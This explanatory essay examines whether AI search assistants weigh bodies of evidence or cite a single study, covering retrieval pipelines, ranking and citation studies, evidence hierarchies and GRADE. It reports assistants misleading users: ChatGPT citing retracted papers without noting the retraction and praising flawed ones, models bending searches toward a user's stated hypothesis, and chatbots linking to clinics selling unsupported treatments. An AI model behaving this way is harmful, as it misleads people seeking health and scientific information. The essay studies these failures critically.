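# Should AI search assistants weigh bodies of evidence or cite the first relevant study?

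## The question and the concepts it needs

An AI search assistant is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text) that searches the web or a database of papers and writes an answer with citations. ChatGPT does this when it searches, as do the AI Overviews above Google's ordinary results. People ask these systems empirical questions, which observation or experiment can help settle, such as whether a drug shortens an illness or whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs. Many of these questions have been the subject of several published studies that vary in quality and do not fully agree. An assistant can base its answer on one of those studies or report what all of them together support.

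*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026) describes an example of the one-study reply. McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT whether there were trustworthy studies on how soy labels affect taste. ChatGPT picked out one study, calling it peer-reviewed and "the most directly relevant". The study was by Brian Wansink, a former Cornell University food researcher, and the journal had retracted it (formally withdrawn it) in April 2017. ChatGPT did not mention this. Human authors make the same mistake, and 19 of the study's 94 citations came after the retraction. McIntosh and Agrawal also asked for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a receptor on immune cells, regulates the immune response. ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper that its journal had retracted in 2024 for falsified data. Two anecdotes can't establish a failure rate, but other researchers have measured how often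 assistants overlook retractions.

The details of the soy retraction fit a 2002 paper by Wansink and S.-B. Park, which the *Journal of Sensory Studies* withdrew because of "major overlap" with an article from 2000, according to the *Retraction Statement* (2017). Duplication does not show that the result was false, but Wansink's wider record gives more ground for doubt. Yeager, in *JAMA Journals Retract Six Papers by Cornell Researcher*, counted 13 retractions by September 2018, and Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2018) noted findings of misconduct and his resignation. A careful answer would have mentioned some of this. Even if the paper had had no problems, one study would have been a thin reply to a user who asked about the research on a topic.

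### Three ways to answer

An assistant can cite one study that matches the question. A match in topic and wording doesn't show how well the researchers did their work or what anyone else found. An assistant can instead count the studies for and against, which is called vote counting, or weigh them by giving more influence to the larger and better-run ones.

Suppose researchers had run seven taste tests of soy labels. In four of them, with 40 tasters each, the label lowered ratings by a full point on a nine-point scale. In the other three, with 1,000 tasters each, ratings fell by a tenth of a point, too little to distinguish from chance. An assistant that cites one study will report either a full point or almost nothing, depending on which study its search ranks first. An assistant that counts studies will report four to three in favour of an effect. An assistant that weights each result by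 its number of tasters will report an average drop of about 0.15 points, which few diners would notice.

Suppose two of the four small tests were the same experiment, published twice. The count would then be three against three, but the weighted average would fall only slightly, from 0.15 to 0.13.

Weighing the evidence is difficult because the assistant has to find all seven tests and someone has to judge their quality. A test with 1,000 tasters who guessed its purpose may deserve less trust than a careful one with 40. Competent reviewers disagree about such judgements. Anyone can check a count, but counting is a poor method because it treats a test with 40 people as equal to one with 1,000.

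### How an assistant puts an answer together

Most assistants rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model writes its answer using both documents fetched for the question and what it learned in training. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traced the steps in 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots. The model either answers from its training or calls a search tool. If it searches, it turns the user's prompt into one or more short queries, and often revises them after seeing the first results, before writing its reply. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825, so a user may get a confident answer to a health question without a new search. Even when the model searches, its answer can leave out a relevant study because the queries miss it, the search engine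 returns only a few pages, or the assistant doesn't choose to cite it.

### The vocabulary of evidence

A primary study is a single piece of original research. For example, in *How soy labeling influences preference and taste*, Wansink, Park and colleagues (2000) served people a food that contained no soy. Tasters who saw soy mentioned on the package wrongly believed the food contained it, and described it as grainier and less flavourful than tasters who saw no soy label did. The body of evidence on a question is all the primary studies that bear on it, with their quality and their disagreements.

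In a randomized trial, chance decides which participants get which treatment. Apart from chance differences, the groups then differ only in treatment, so a difference in outcome suggests that the treatment caused it. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, lists an example from 2022. Avenell, Bolland and two colleagues alerted authors that their systematic reviews and guidelines cited retracted research, and tested whether also alerting coauthors or editors helped.

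In an observational study, researchers record what people do without assigning them to different conditions. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. Users clicked a search result on 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI Overview, and on 15% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not be the cause, because Google shows them more often for long queries and for questions, and people who type those might click less anyway. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for features of the query and for each person's habits, and the gap remained. They still did not claim that the summaries caused it, since statistical adjustment accounts only for measured differences.

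The gap of seven percentage points is an effect size, a measure of how large a difference or relationship a study found. The size of an effect matters separately from whether the effect exists. In the invented taste tests, a difference of a full point on the scale might persuade a manufacturer to change the package, but a tenth of a point would not.

A confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults in June whether they ever use an AI chatbot, 51% said yes, with a margin of error of 1.8 points at the 95% confidence level, so the interval runs from 49.2% to 52.8%. The 95% level means that if Pew repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true share. The two-point rise from 49% in February is weak evidence of growth, because the margin of error on a difference between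 two surveys is wider than the margin on either one.

Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether its finding holds. A second team that served soy-labelled food to new tasters would be replicating Wansink's experiment. A paper that reuses the old data is not a replication, but it can look like independent support in a list of search results.

In a systematic review, researchers search for every relevant study by a stated method and appraise each one. For their 2013 review of vitamin C and the common cold, Hemilä and Chalker gathered 29 trial comparisons with more than 11,000 participants. In the general population, people who took the vitamin regularly caught colds about as often as people who did not. In five small trials with marathon runners, skiers and soldiers, taking it regularly roughly halved the risk. If an assistant's search turned up one of those five trials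 first, the assistant could cite it accurately and still mislead nearly everyone who asked.

### Where the worry comes from

Medicine faced this problem with human experts long before search assistants existed. In a traditional medical review, one specialist summarized the literature and chose which studies to mention. In 1987 the physician Cynthia Mulrow examined 50 reviews from four leading medical journals. Only one clearly explained how its author had found, selected and checked the information in it. Readers of the other 49 could not tell whether the author had left a study out because it was weak or inconvenient, or had not known about it.

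The British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane complained in 1979 that his profession had no organised, regularly updated summary of all the relevant randomized trials. The organisation now named after him began supplying such summaries in 1993, and they became central to evidence-based medicine, the movement to base treatment decisions on systematically gathered research. To avoid selective citation, its reviewers write down their question, search terms and rules for including studies before they look at the results, then report every study that qualifies, whatever it found.

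Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made this point for general readers in his 2014 essay "Beware the Man of One Study". Suppose many groups test a drug that does nothing. Chance scatters their results around zero, and a few land well on the positive side. Someone who knows only one of those few has a genuine, peer-reviewed citation for a false belief. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, each test of a useless drug has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an effect, whether helpful or harmful. Twenty independent tests have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one such result.

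Alexander also discussed the minimum wage, where economists' estimates vary so widely that either political side can list studies in its favour. Adding citations does not help if someone has picked them to support one side. Assistants seldom give only one link; Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, counted an average of 9.5 references per ChatGPT response in July 2025. Even that many references can all come from one side of a dispute or trace back to one experiment.

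Readers can abuse this argument by dismissing any result they dislike as one study among many. That objection has force only if the other studies exist, and anyone who raises it should say what those studies found.

### Who asks, and who checks

Health questions best show how much depends on the way AI search assistants use evidence. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 34% of US adults said they use AI chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 22% said they do so to get information about treatments. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Worldwide, OpenAI counts more than 230 million people a week who ask ChatGPT health or wellness questions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026).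 A body of studies could not answer all of these questions, since many people want help with a lab result.

Most users treat AI health advice as a supplement to ordinary care, according to Gallup, but 14% of recent users said it had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days.

Few readers open the sources an AI answer cites. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. The figure is approximate because they counted only the first three cited links and collected the result pages in April, some weeks after the panelists had searched. Ouyang and Narechania watched 12 undergraduates use nine assistants. The students seldom opened a reference, even though they had been asked to judge whether the answers were accurate. The click rate was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%. Their satisfaction mostly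 stayed above 4 on a five-point scale. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with the much larger study by Chapekis and colleagues.

In surveys, people report clicking links more often than browsing records show. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 33% of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often click the links. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reported an Ipsos study in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. That study was done for British publishers, who have a stake in the result. Amy Ross Arguedas, who works on the Reuters Institute's surveys, cautioned in the institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds respectable. The browsing records deserve more weight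 here, at least for Google's summaries in early 2025.

Click rates were low before AI, and on pages without an AI Overview people clicked a result on only 15% of visits. But AI has changed the work left to the reader. A search engine gives users a page of links and lets them choose, as Ouyang and Narechania point out, whereas an assistant selects the references and writes the answer itself. A diligent user who opened the soy paper would probably have seen the retraction notice, but could have opened every link in the reply without learning about the studies the assistant had left out.

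## How assistants find and choose what to cite

An assistant decides whether to search, writes queries, ranks the matching pages, keeps the top few, reads them, writes the reply and attaches citations. A study can be left out at any of these seven steps. The assistant has little information about a study's quality in the early steps and the most when it reads the page, but little of that information appears in the finished answer.

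### Deciding to search and writing the query

A model that answers without searching relies only on what its training data contained about a study, so it may repeat a finding that was later retracted. Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT searched less often for health prompts than for travel prompts. The developer's instructions partly explain whether a model searches, but the model itself matters more. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 of the 1,000 test prompts, down from 634 but still more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat.

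Searching did not always improve the answer. On prompts where GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, its factuality score averaged 3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.81 when search was switched off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.29 with search and 3.41 without it. Language models graded the answers, and their scores were within one point of human graders' scores only 67% to 77% of the time, so Claude's small drop is weak evidence that search made its answers worse.

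When an assistant searches, it first has to shorten the question. About 80% of the prompts in the donated conversations had more than 20 terms, and almost all the search queries had fewer than 15. Shortening the question can remove a user's request for trustworthy evidence. The assistant could also add "systematic review" to the query, which would make the search engine more likely to return one.

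Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, recorded what ChatGPT adds to its search queries when the question is commercial. They sent 651 questions about US home internet service to a small ChatGPT model 13 times, using its programming interface to see queries and ranked results that are hidden from ordinary users. The model kept 43% of the question's words in its queries. It added the current year to 23% of them and a brand the user had not named to 28%. In a health query, an added year would probably favour new pages over an older review, such as the 2013 review of vitamin C and colds. Two runs on the same day shared only 2.7% of their queries and 15% of the pages they cited.

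### Leading questions

A search for "benefits of vitamin C for colds" favours pages that discuss benefits. A trial that found no benefit has less text to match, so it may never reach the assistant. Users can skew a search this way without meaning to. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked people to look up a food whose health effects they were unsure about. Their search terms leaned towards what they already believed, though only 8% said they had wanted to confirm a belief.

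Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned search terms. People who searched Google for the health benefits of caffeine afterwards rated its effects at 5.06 on a seven-point scale, those who searched for its risks rated them at 3.51, and those who searched for both rated them at 4.43. The difference vanished in a follow-up where everyone saw the same results under different search terms, so it came from the results, not from the wording of the task. In a study of 346 Dutch students, 52% of those who had searched for benefits took home a caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

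ChatGPT's replies had a similar influence. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people GPT-3.5's answers to opposite versions of a query. Although the answers mentioned the other side, people's beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which version they saw. GPT-3.5 is an old model and did not search, so the size of the effect may not hold for current assistants. As a remedy, Leung and Urminsky instructed a chatbot to cover several perspectives at the same length, and users rated its answers as no less useful or relevant.

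More recent models are still swayed by a user's hypothesis when they search. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on artificial collections of pages that supported a right and a wrong answer equally, and gave them a hypothesis before they searched. A wrong hypothesis lowered the worst-affected model's accuracy by 43.5 percentage points. The bias arose during retrieval in GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, but after the model had opened the pages in Claude Haiku. The pages supporting each answer used different vocabulary, so a query that repeated the user's words would have retrieved pages that supported the user's hypothesis. Real literatures rarely divide this clearly by vocabulary, so the loss may be smaller there.

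Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, removed the search step. They gave eight models abstracts of the same clinical trials and asked either how effective or how ineffective a treatment was. The answers to the two questions pointed in the same direction in 72.0% of pairs. When they asked the positive question twice, the answers agreed in 76.2% of pairs. With the evidence fixed, changing the slant of the question therefore lowered agreement by about four points, much less than the 23.8% of pairs that disagreed when the wording stayed the same.

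### Ranking by similarity

Many search systems convert the question and each page into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system can then score each page by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the list for the question and d is the list for the document. The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

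Suppose a user asks "Does vitamin C stop colds?" and an embedding has three numbers. The first measures everyday talk about vitamins and colds, the second measures clinical vocabulary, and the third measures discussion of research methods. The question scores (3, 1, 0). A news story about one small trial, headlined "Vitamin C stops colds in runners", scores (3, 1, 1). A systematic review titled "Ascorbic acid supplementation and the incidence of acute upper respiratory infection" scores (2, 3, 2).

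The story's similarity to the question is 10 / (√10 × √11), or 0.95. The review's is 9 / (√10 × √17), or 0.69. The story ranks first, even if the review includes that trial and two dozen others. The review would have scored 0.79 without the passages about its methods, which let a reader judge it.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and training places "ascorbic acid" close to "vitamin C", so the gap would usually be narrower, though it does not disappear. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested embedding-based search tools such as Contriever and found that they favoured short documents, literal word matches, repeated names and material near the start of a text. When the researchers combined these features in a document that lacked the answer, the tools chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time.

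Commercial search engines keep their ranking methods secret and rank pages by more than similarity. In the replays by Chen and Koudas, a page's rank in ChatGPT's results had a correlation of only 0.20 with its closeness in meaning to the queries, and 0.08 with plain word matching. Most of the ordering came from signals that Chen and Koudas could not observe. Some of those signals may correlate with reliability, but the cosine formula does not include sample size, randomization or retraction. Developers can add a later step to reorder results by study quality.

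### From search results to citations

The search engine passes only its top-ranked pages to the assistant. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, DeepSeek's search returned about 5 pages per query and ChatGPT's about 14. Across all the queries for one prompt, the totals averaged 14 for DeepSeek and 43 for ChatGPT. Fourteen pages are too few to cover 29 vitamin C trials separately, but the review that combined them can fit on one page, so whether the search returns that review matters more than how many other pages it returns.

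The choice of sources also depends on which company makes the assistant. Ten websites supplied 21% of ChatGPT's search results and 32% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube dominated both lists but were absent from Claude's. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), a comparison of search systems on 11,000 real queries, likewise found that the same query can lead to very different sets of sources.

The assistant can first see how a study was done when it reads a page. A journal page may give the design, the number of participants, the funding and any retraction notice, while a news story about the study may give none of these. The assistant may also receive only part of a long document. In one experiment, discussed below, the search tool passed on at most the first 10,000 characters of each page, or roughly 1,600 words, and limitations often appear later than that in a journal article.

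Models can also overlook problems with a paper when asked about it directly. According to a BMJ blog post, researchers had ChatGPT analyse 217 retracted or otherwise problematic papers, and it never flagged a retraction. It praised some as "world-leading".

The assistant then cites a small part of what it found in its reply. Amani and colleagues calculated that ChatGPT cited 13% of the pages its searches returned, Claude 20% and DeepSeek 34%. Grok cited 1.8% in its app but about 25% through its programming interface, so the share depends on the product's design as well as the model. A low share isn't necessarily a fault, since many results are irrelevant or repeat each other.

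More seriously, citations do not fully show what an answer is based on. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. At least another 15% were not supported by any retrieved page and probably came from training. These claims scored lowest for factuality, at 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims with a supporting citation beside them on ChatGPT.

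### Do assistants cite the first relevant source?

Assistants cite top-ranked pages far more often than others. In the replays by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages ranked first, 12% of those ranked six to ten and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. A good search engine puts the most relevant pages at the top, so these figures don't show that the model favours pages simply because they come first.

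To separate the two explanations, Chen and Koudas rotated the order of eight real sources for each of 100 questions. They tested two small, cheap models, one behind ChatGPT and one behind Gemini. The ChatGPT model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. The Gemini model cited it in 57% to 59% of answers regardless of its position.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, ran a stricter test with a larger model, GPT-5.4. They let it search the web to answer 129 everyday questions and saved every step. It cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at rank one and 42.8% of those at rank five. They then took 113 pairs of documents that supported the same fact, swapped the positions of the two documents in each pair, left everything else unchanged, and had the model write the answer again. A document was 7.9 percentage points more likely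 to be cited when it was placed above the other (confidence interval 1.1 to 14.9), but this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests they ran. In 56 new pairs, the estimated effect was exactly zero, with an interval from −5.4 to 5.4.

Order therefore accounts for at most a modest part of the 42-point gap in Selvam and Ghosh's data, and relevance probably explains much of the rest. GPT-5.4's typical answer also cited six documents. The premise that assistants cite the first relevant study is too simple. An assistant chooses among pages that its search has already ranked, and that ranking is the step most likely to keep a better study from being cited. Chen and Koudas found that, for ChatGPT, retrieval explained 32% of the variation in citations among pages of the same website, while the properties of the pages explained 2.8%.

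Assistants come closest to simply citing the first relevant study when two sources are nearly identical. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) ran 252,000 trials on six models. In each trial, they gave a model two product reviews that differed in one feature and recorded which one it cited first. About 86% of answers cited only one source. When the reviews differed only in their order, the models almost always cited the earlier one first. That preference does little harm if two pages carry the same information.

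Other features in these trials matter more for scientific questions. A review dated 2026 beat the same review dated 2019 in all six models, with odds ranging from 14 to 1 to more than 10,000 to 1. Confident wording beat hedged wording, with odds ranging from 2.7 to 1 to 754 to 1. Evidence for a claim, such as test results or certifications, also helped, but in most of the models it helped less than a recent date.

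If models treat research in the same way, they will cite a bold new press release over a cautious older review. The trials give limited support for that prediction. They covered consumer products such as vacuum cleaners and fitness trackers, and the hedged version of one review read "might possibly deliver cleaning", which is clumsier than a careful scientist would write. The researchers work at Sprinklr, a company that sells this kind of analysis to brands. None of the experiments tested a weak study against a strong one on the same question.

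Results also vary by chance. When Selvam and Ghosh had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers from identical material, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a given document changed. Auditors who collect one answer per question will mistake some of this noise for a preference.

### What the cited sources are

A website's popularity affects whether assistants cite it, though researchers measure this in different ways. Amani and colleagues found that the pages assistants cited came from busier websites than the average page in their search results. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. It found that all the AI engines except ChatGPT cited less popular websites than the traditional engines returned. Both findings can be true, because an assistant may search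 a more obscure part of the web and still prefer the best-known sites it finds there. Traffic is a poor guide to evidence, since far more people visit Reddit than any medical journal.

Zhang and colleagues found that AI search engines did no better than Google and Bing on credibility ratings. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), which drew on 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025, found that AI search linked to fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than traditional search. Such ratings usually apply to whole websites, so a sound trial and a weak one in the same journal get the same rating.

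Some of the pages that assistants cite are written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about health, politics and the environment. They ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, which classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

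The true share could be higher, because Pangram missed 31% of a test set of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. It could also be lower, because the researchers could not extract text from 27% of the cited links, some of which led to PDF files, the usual format for research papers. If none of that 27% led to AI writing, the share would fall to about 12%. An AI-written page can be accurate, but one that only summarizes a study adds no evidence of its own.

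Commercial pages are a clearer danger. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that Jeremy Snyder and colleagues asked six chatbots questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, 23.4% of which went to businesses that sell treatments. Many stem-cell clinics make claims about these conditions that research does not support. Similarity ranking tends to favor their pages because they answer the question in the words a worried parent would type.

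Of the for-profit links, 17.3% led to providers of applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that the researchers had not asked about. They believe these clinics published pages on stem cells purely to appear in searches.

Telling a model which sites to trust may not keep weak sources out of its answers. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that a list of trusted websites in the instructions failed to do so in a test on Icelandic questions. But the chatbots in Snyder's study showed that an assistant can answer the questions they were given with almost no links to sellers. For-profit providers made up 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% from Gemini, 24% from ChatGPT, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok on the same questions.

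## Grading the quality of a study

An assistant that finds several studies still has to decide how much weight to give each one. Medical researchers have detailed rules for this, and developers have begun building versions of them into search.

### The evidence hierarchy

An evidence hierarchy ranks study designs by how well they guard against error. Medical teachers usually draw it as a pyramid. Case series, in which doctors describe patients who all had the same treatment, are near the bottom. They have no untreated patients for comparison, so nobody can tell how many of the treated patients would have recovered anyway.

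Case-control and cohort studies rank in the middle. In a case-control study, researchers start with people who have a disease and people who do not, then look back at what each group did. In a cohort study, they follow treated and untreated people over time to see who develops the outcome. Either design can mislead when some other factor differs between the groups, a problem called confounding. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of several case-control studies that found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee. The real cause was smoking, and smokers drank more coffee.

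A randomized trial would have spread the smokers, and every unmeasured trait, about evenly between the groups. Many trials are also double-blind, so neither the participants nor the investigators know who is getting the treatment. *Biostatistics for Evidence‐Based Medicine* explains that this keeps their expectations from affecting the care or the measurements. Systematic reviews of good trials rank highest because they draw on all the trials instead of one.

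This order applies to questions about what a treatment or policy does, but a good survey is better than any trial for estimating how many adults use chatbots.

### How GRADE rates a body of evidence

A badly run trial can be less reliable than a careful cohort study, so study design alone isn't enough to judge a result. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a method for rating the certainty of a whole body of evidence. Work on it began in 2000, and more than 120 organisations now endorse or use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* Reviewers rate each outcome separately because the same trials may measure deaths well and pain badly.

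The rating has four levels. High certainty means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate means the true effect is probably close but could be substantially different. Low means their confidence is limited, and very low means the true effect probably differs substantially from the estimate.

Randomized trials start at high and non-randomized studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

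- Risk of bias: flaws in the way researchers ran the studies may have pushed the results in one direction. For example, staff may have been able to foresee which group the next patient would join.
- Inconsistency: the studies' results differ by more than chance would explain, and no one can say why.
- Indirectness: the studies covered different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
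- Imprecision: the confidence interval is so wide that its two ends would lead to different decisions.
- Publication bias: researchers or sponsors have probably left disappointing results unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues suspect this when the available studies are all small and companies paid for most of them, as with 11 industry-sponsored trials of flavonoids for haemorrhoids.

Reviewers can also raise the rating of well-run observational studies when the effect is large. They measure its size with the relative risk, which is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can add one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can add two, because confounding seldom produces differences that large. The odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for babies who slept on their backs, which would raise that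 evidence from low to moderate. A second reason to raise the rating is a dose-response gradient, in which more treatment goes with a larger effect, though the coffee studies had one too. *Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews* lists a third, that any remaining confounding would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

Flawed trials can distort the estimated effect of a treatment as well as reduce certainty about it. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia that Guyatt and colleagues describe, the estimated reduction in hospital stay was 1.0 day in three trials at low risk of bias (1,288 patients) and 4.4 days in six trials at high risk (359 patients). The reviewers based their conclusion only on the three better trials and did not lower their certainty rating for risk of bias. An assistant that cited one of the other six would probably have exaggerated the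 benefit several times over.

### Grading an example

*New evidence pyramid* (Murad, Asi and colleagues, 2016) cites a meta-analysis of five randomized trials of tight blood sugar control in hospital patients who were not critically ill. The relative risk of death was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.72 to 1.25).

The evidence starts with a high rating because the studies are randomized trials. Most did not adequately conceal which group the next patient would join, or blind the people involved, so the rating falls one level to moderate. The confidence interval runs from a 28% reduction in deaths to a 25% increase. Core GRADE, a simplified version of the method, usually subtracts two levels when an interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. That lowers the rating to very low, even if the trials agree and enrolled the right patients. Five trials are too few for the usual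 statistical tests of publication bias, which need at least ten.

Another reviewer might subtract only one level for imprecision and finish at low. Blinding can matter here because doctors who know which patients are in the treatment group may care for them differently, though someone could argue that it matters less because expectations don't affect whether a patient counts as dead. On either rating, an assistant that wrote "a meta-analysis of randomized trials found that tight control cuts deaths by 5%" would be citing a type of study from the top of the evidence pyramid for a claim that nobody knows to be true.

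Reviewers also set different thresholds for calling a study at high risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues describe one team that required one serious flaw, another that required two out of seven possible flaws, and a third that required three out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two flaws reasonable and a higher one questionable. They also doubt that anyone will ever learn how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

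### Objections to the hierarchy

Murad and colleagues proposed two changes to the pyramid. They made the lines between study designs wavy, to show that a good observational study can outrank a poor trial. They also removed systematic reviews from the top and redrew them as a lens for viewing the other studies, because a review can be no stronger than the studies in it. Their example is a meta-analysis of 112 case series on tears of the aorta, the body's main artery. Death rates were 9% after repair from inside the artery, 19% after open surgery and 46% without an operation. Surgeons may have operated on the patients who were most likely to survive, and combining 112 series does not remove that problem. A search assistant that preferred anything labelled "meta-analysis" would rank this one above a well-run trial.

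The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that even a perfect trial shows only that a treatment worked for the people in it, under the trial's conditions. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), she and Jeremy Hardie discuss small school classes, which a large randomized experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s found raised test scores. When California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, it had to hire many inexperienced teachers and take over rooms used for other purposes, and the expected gains did not appear.

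GRADE partly addresses this objection by lowering evidence ratings for indirectness. But reviewers can only do that if they know which differences matter, and a trial report may not mention that the result depended on a supply of trained teachers.

In some fields trials are impossible or unethical, since no one can randomly assign people to decades of traffic noise or pregnant women to use cannabis. Standard GRADE would start evidence on such harms at low, but *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that critics have questioned whether trials deserve their higher starting point. Some reviewers have therefore started observational studies higher. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Noise Annoyance* started them at high because its reviewers had already compared each study with an ideal experiment when they judged its risk of bias. *The impact of using cannabis during pregnancy on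 the infant and mother* did the same because it treated cannabis use as a predictor of later health, not as a treatment. One public health system described in *Rating the quality of a body of evidence*, a survey of rating methods, starts some non-randomized studies at moderate.

Reviewers can defensibly start their certainty ratings at different levels, but this makes the labels hard to compare. If an assistant finds "high certainty" in one review and "low certainty" in another, the starting level may be the only difference. The assistant should check that level before it repeats either label.

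### Adding source quality to the ranking

The simplest way to bring quality into a search is to multiply each document's similarity to the question by a number for how trustworthy its type of source usually is:

score = similarity × source prior

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) set the priors in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by judgement: 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

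In the earlier vitamin C example, a news story about one small trial had a similarity of 0.95 to the question, and the systematic review had 0.69. With these priors, the story scores 0.95 × 0.75, or 0.71, and the review scores 0.69 × 0.95, or 0.66. The story still ranks first, but the gap has shrunk from 0.26 to about 0.06. The same text on a blog would have scored 0.48 and ranked below the review.

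In their July 2026 test, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon ran ten health queries on a collection of 120 documents, ten of which they had written to be misleading. Precision at five, the share of the top five results that are relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72, or from an average of 2.4 relevant documents to 3.6.

Relevance in this test meant being on the right topic, so the gain does not show that users would have seen better studies. The number of misleading documents is a better measure of quality, and across the ten queries it fell only from 16 of the 50 top places to 14. For two queries it rose. Every misleading document was also accurately labeled as AI-generated or user-generated, which made the test easier. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon did not test for statistical significance and call the results exploratory.

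A more basic limit is that the formula, like the credibility ratings of whole websites, measures a source's reputation rather than a study's quality. It gives every peer-reviewed paper 0.95 and would give Wansink's withdrawn soy paper the same score.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* that a source's reputation may not match its reliability, and they estimate reliability from the sources' own answers. Their system asks every source a set of factual questions and takes a majority vote on each question. It scores each source by how often it agreed with the majority, gives higher scorers more weight, and repeats the process until the weights settle. The method needs no human fact-checkers, but it depends on the sources making different mistakes. If five websites repeat one press release and a sixth reports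 a systematic review that contradicts it, the sixth will lose the first vote and have less weight in the next.

### META-RAG

*META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that assesses individual articles. For each medical exam question, the system retrieves 15 articles from a collection of more than four million in PubMed, a database of medical research, and puts them through three analyses.

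The first analysis scores reliability. An article gets one to seven points for its publication type and up to one more for being recent. A language model then adjusts the score by answering three questions about the article's methods.

The second analysis removes articles that conflict with the rest. A language model compares each article with each possible answer to the exam question and records a 1 if the article supports the answer or a 0 if it opposes it. The system measures the disagreement among these codes with a standard formula from meta-analysis, then measures it again with each article left out:

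Δ = (disagreement among all articles − disagreement without this one) / disagreement among all articles

Suppose four articles support an answer and one opposes it. Removing the opposing article eliminates the disagreement, so its Δ is 1. Removing a supporting article leaves the group more evenly divided, so its Δ is negative. The system drops any article whose Δ is too high, unless its reliability score is above a cutoff.

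The third analysis, which Sun and colleagues call extrapolation, rates how well an article applies to the patient in the question. A language model compares the patient with the people, treatments and outcomes in the article. The final ranking score is

score = reliability² × applicability

Squaring the reliability score gives it more influence. An article with a reliability of 6 and an applicability of 0.5 scores 18, while one with a reliability of 3 and a perfect applicability of 1 scores 9.

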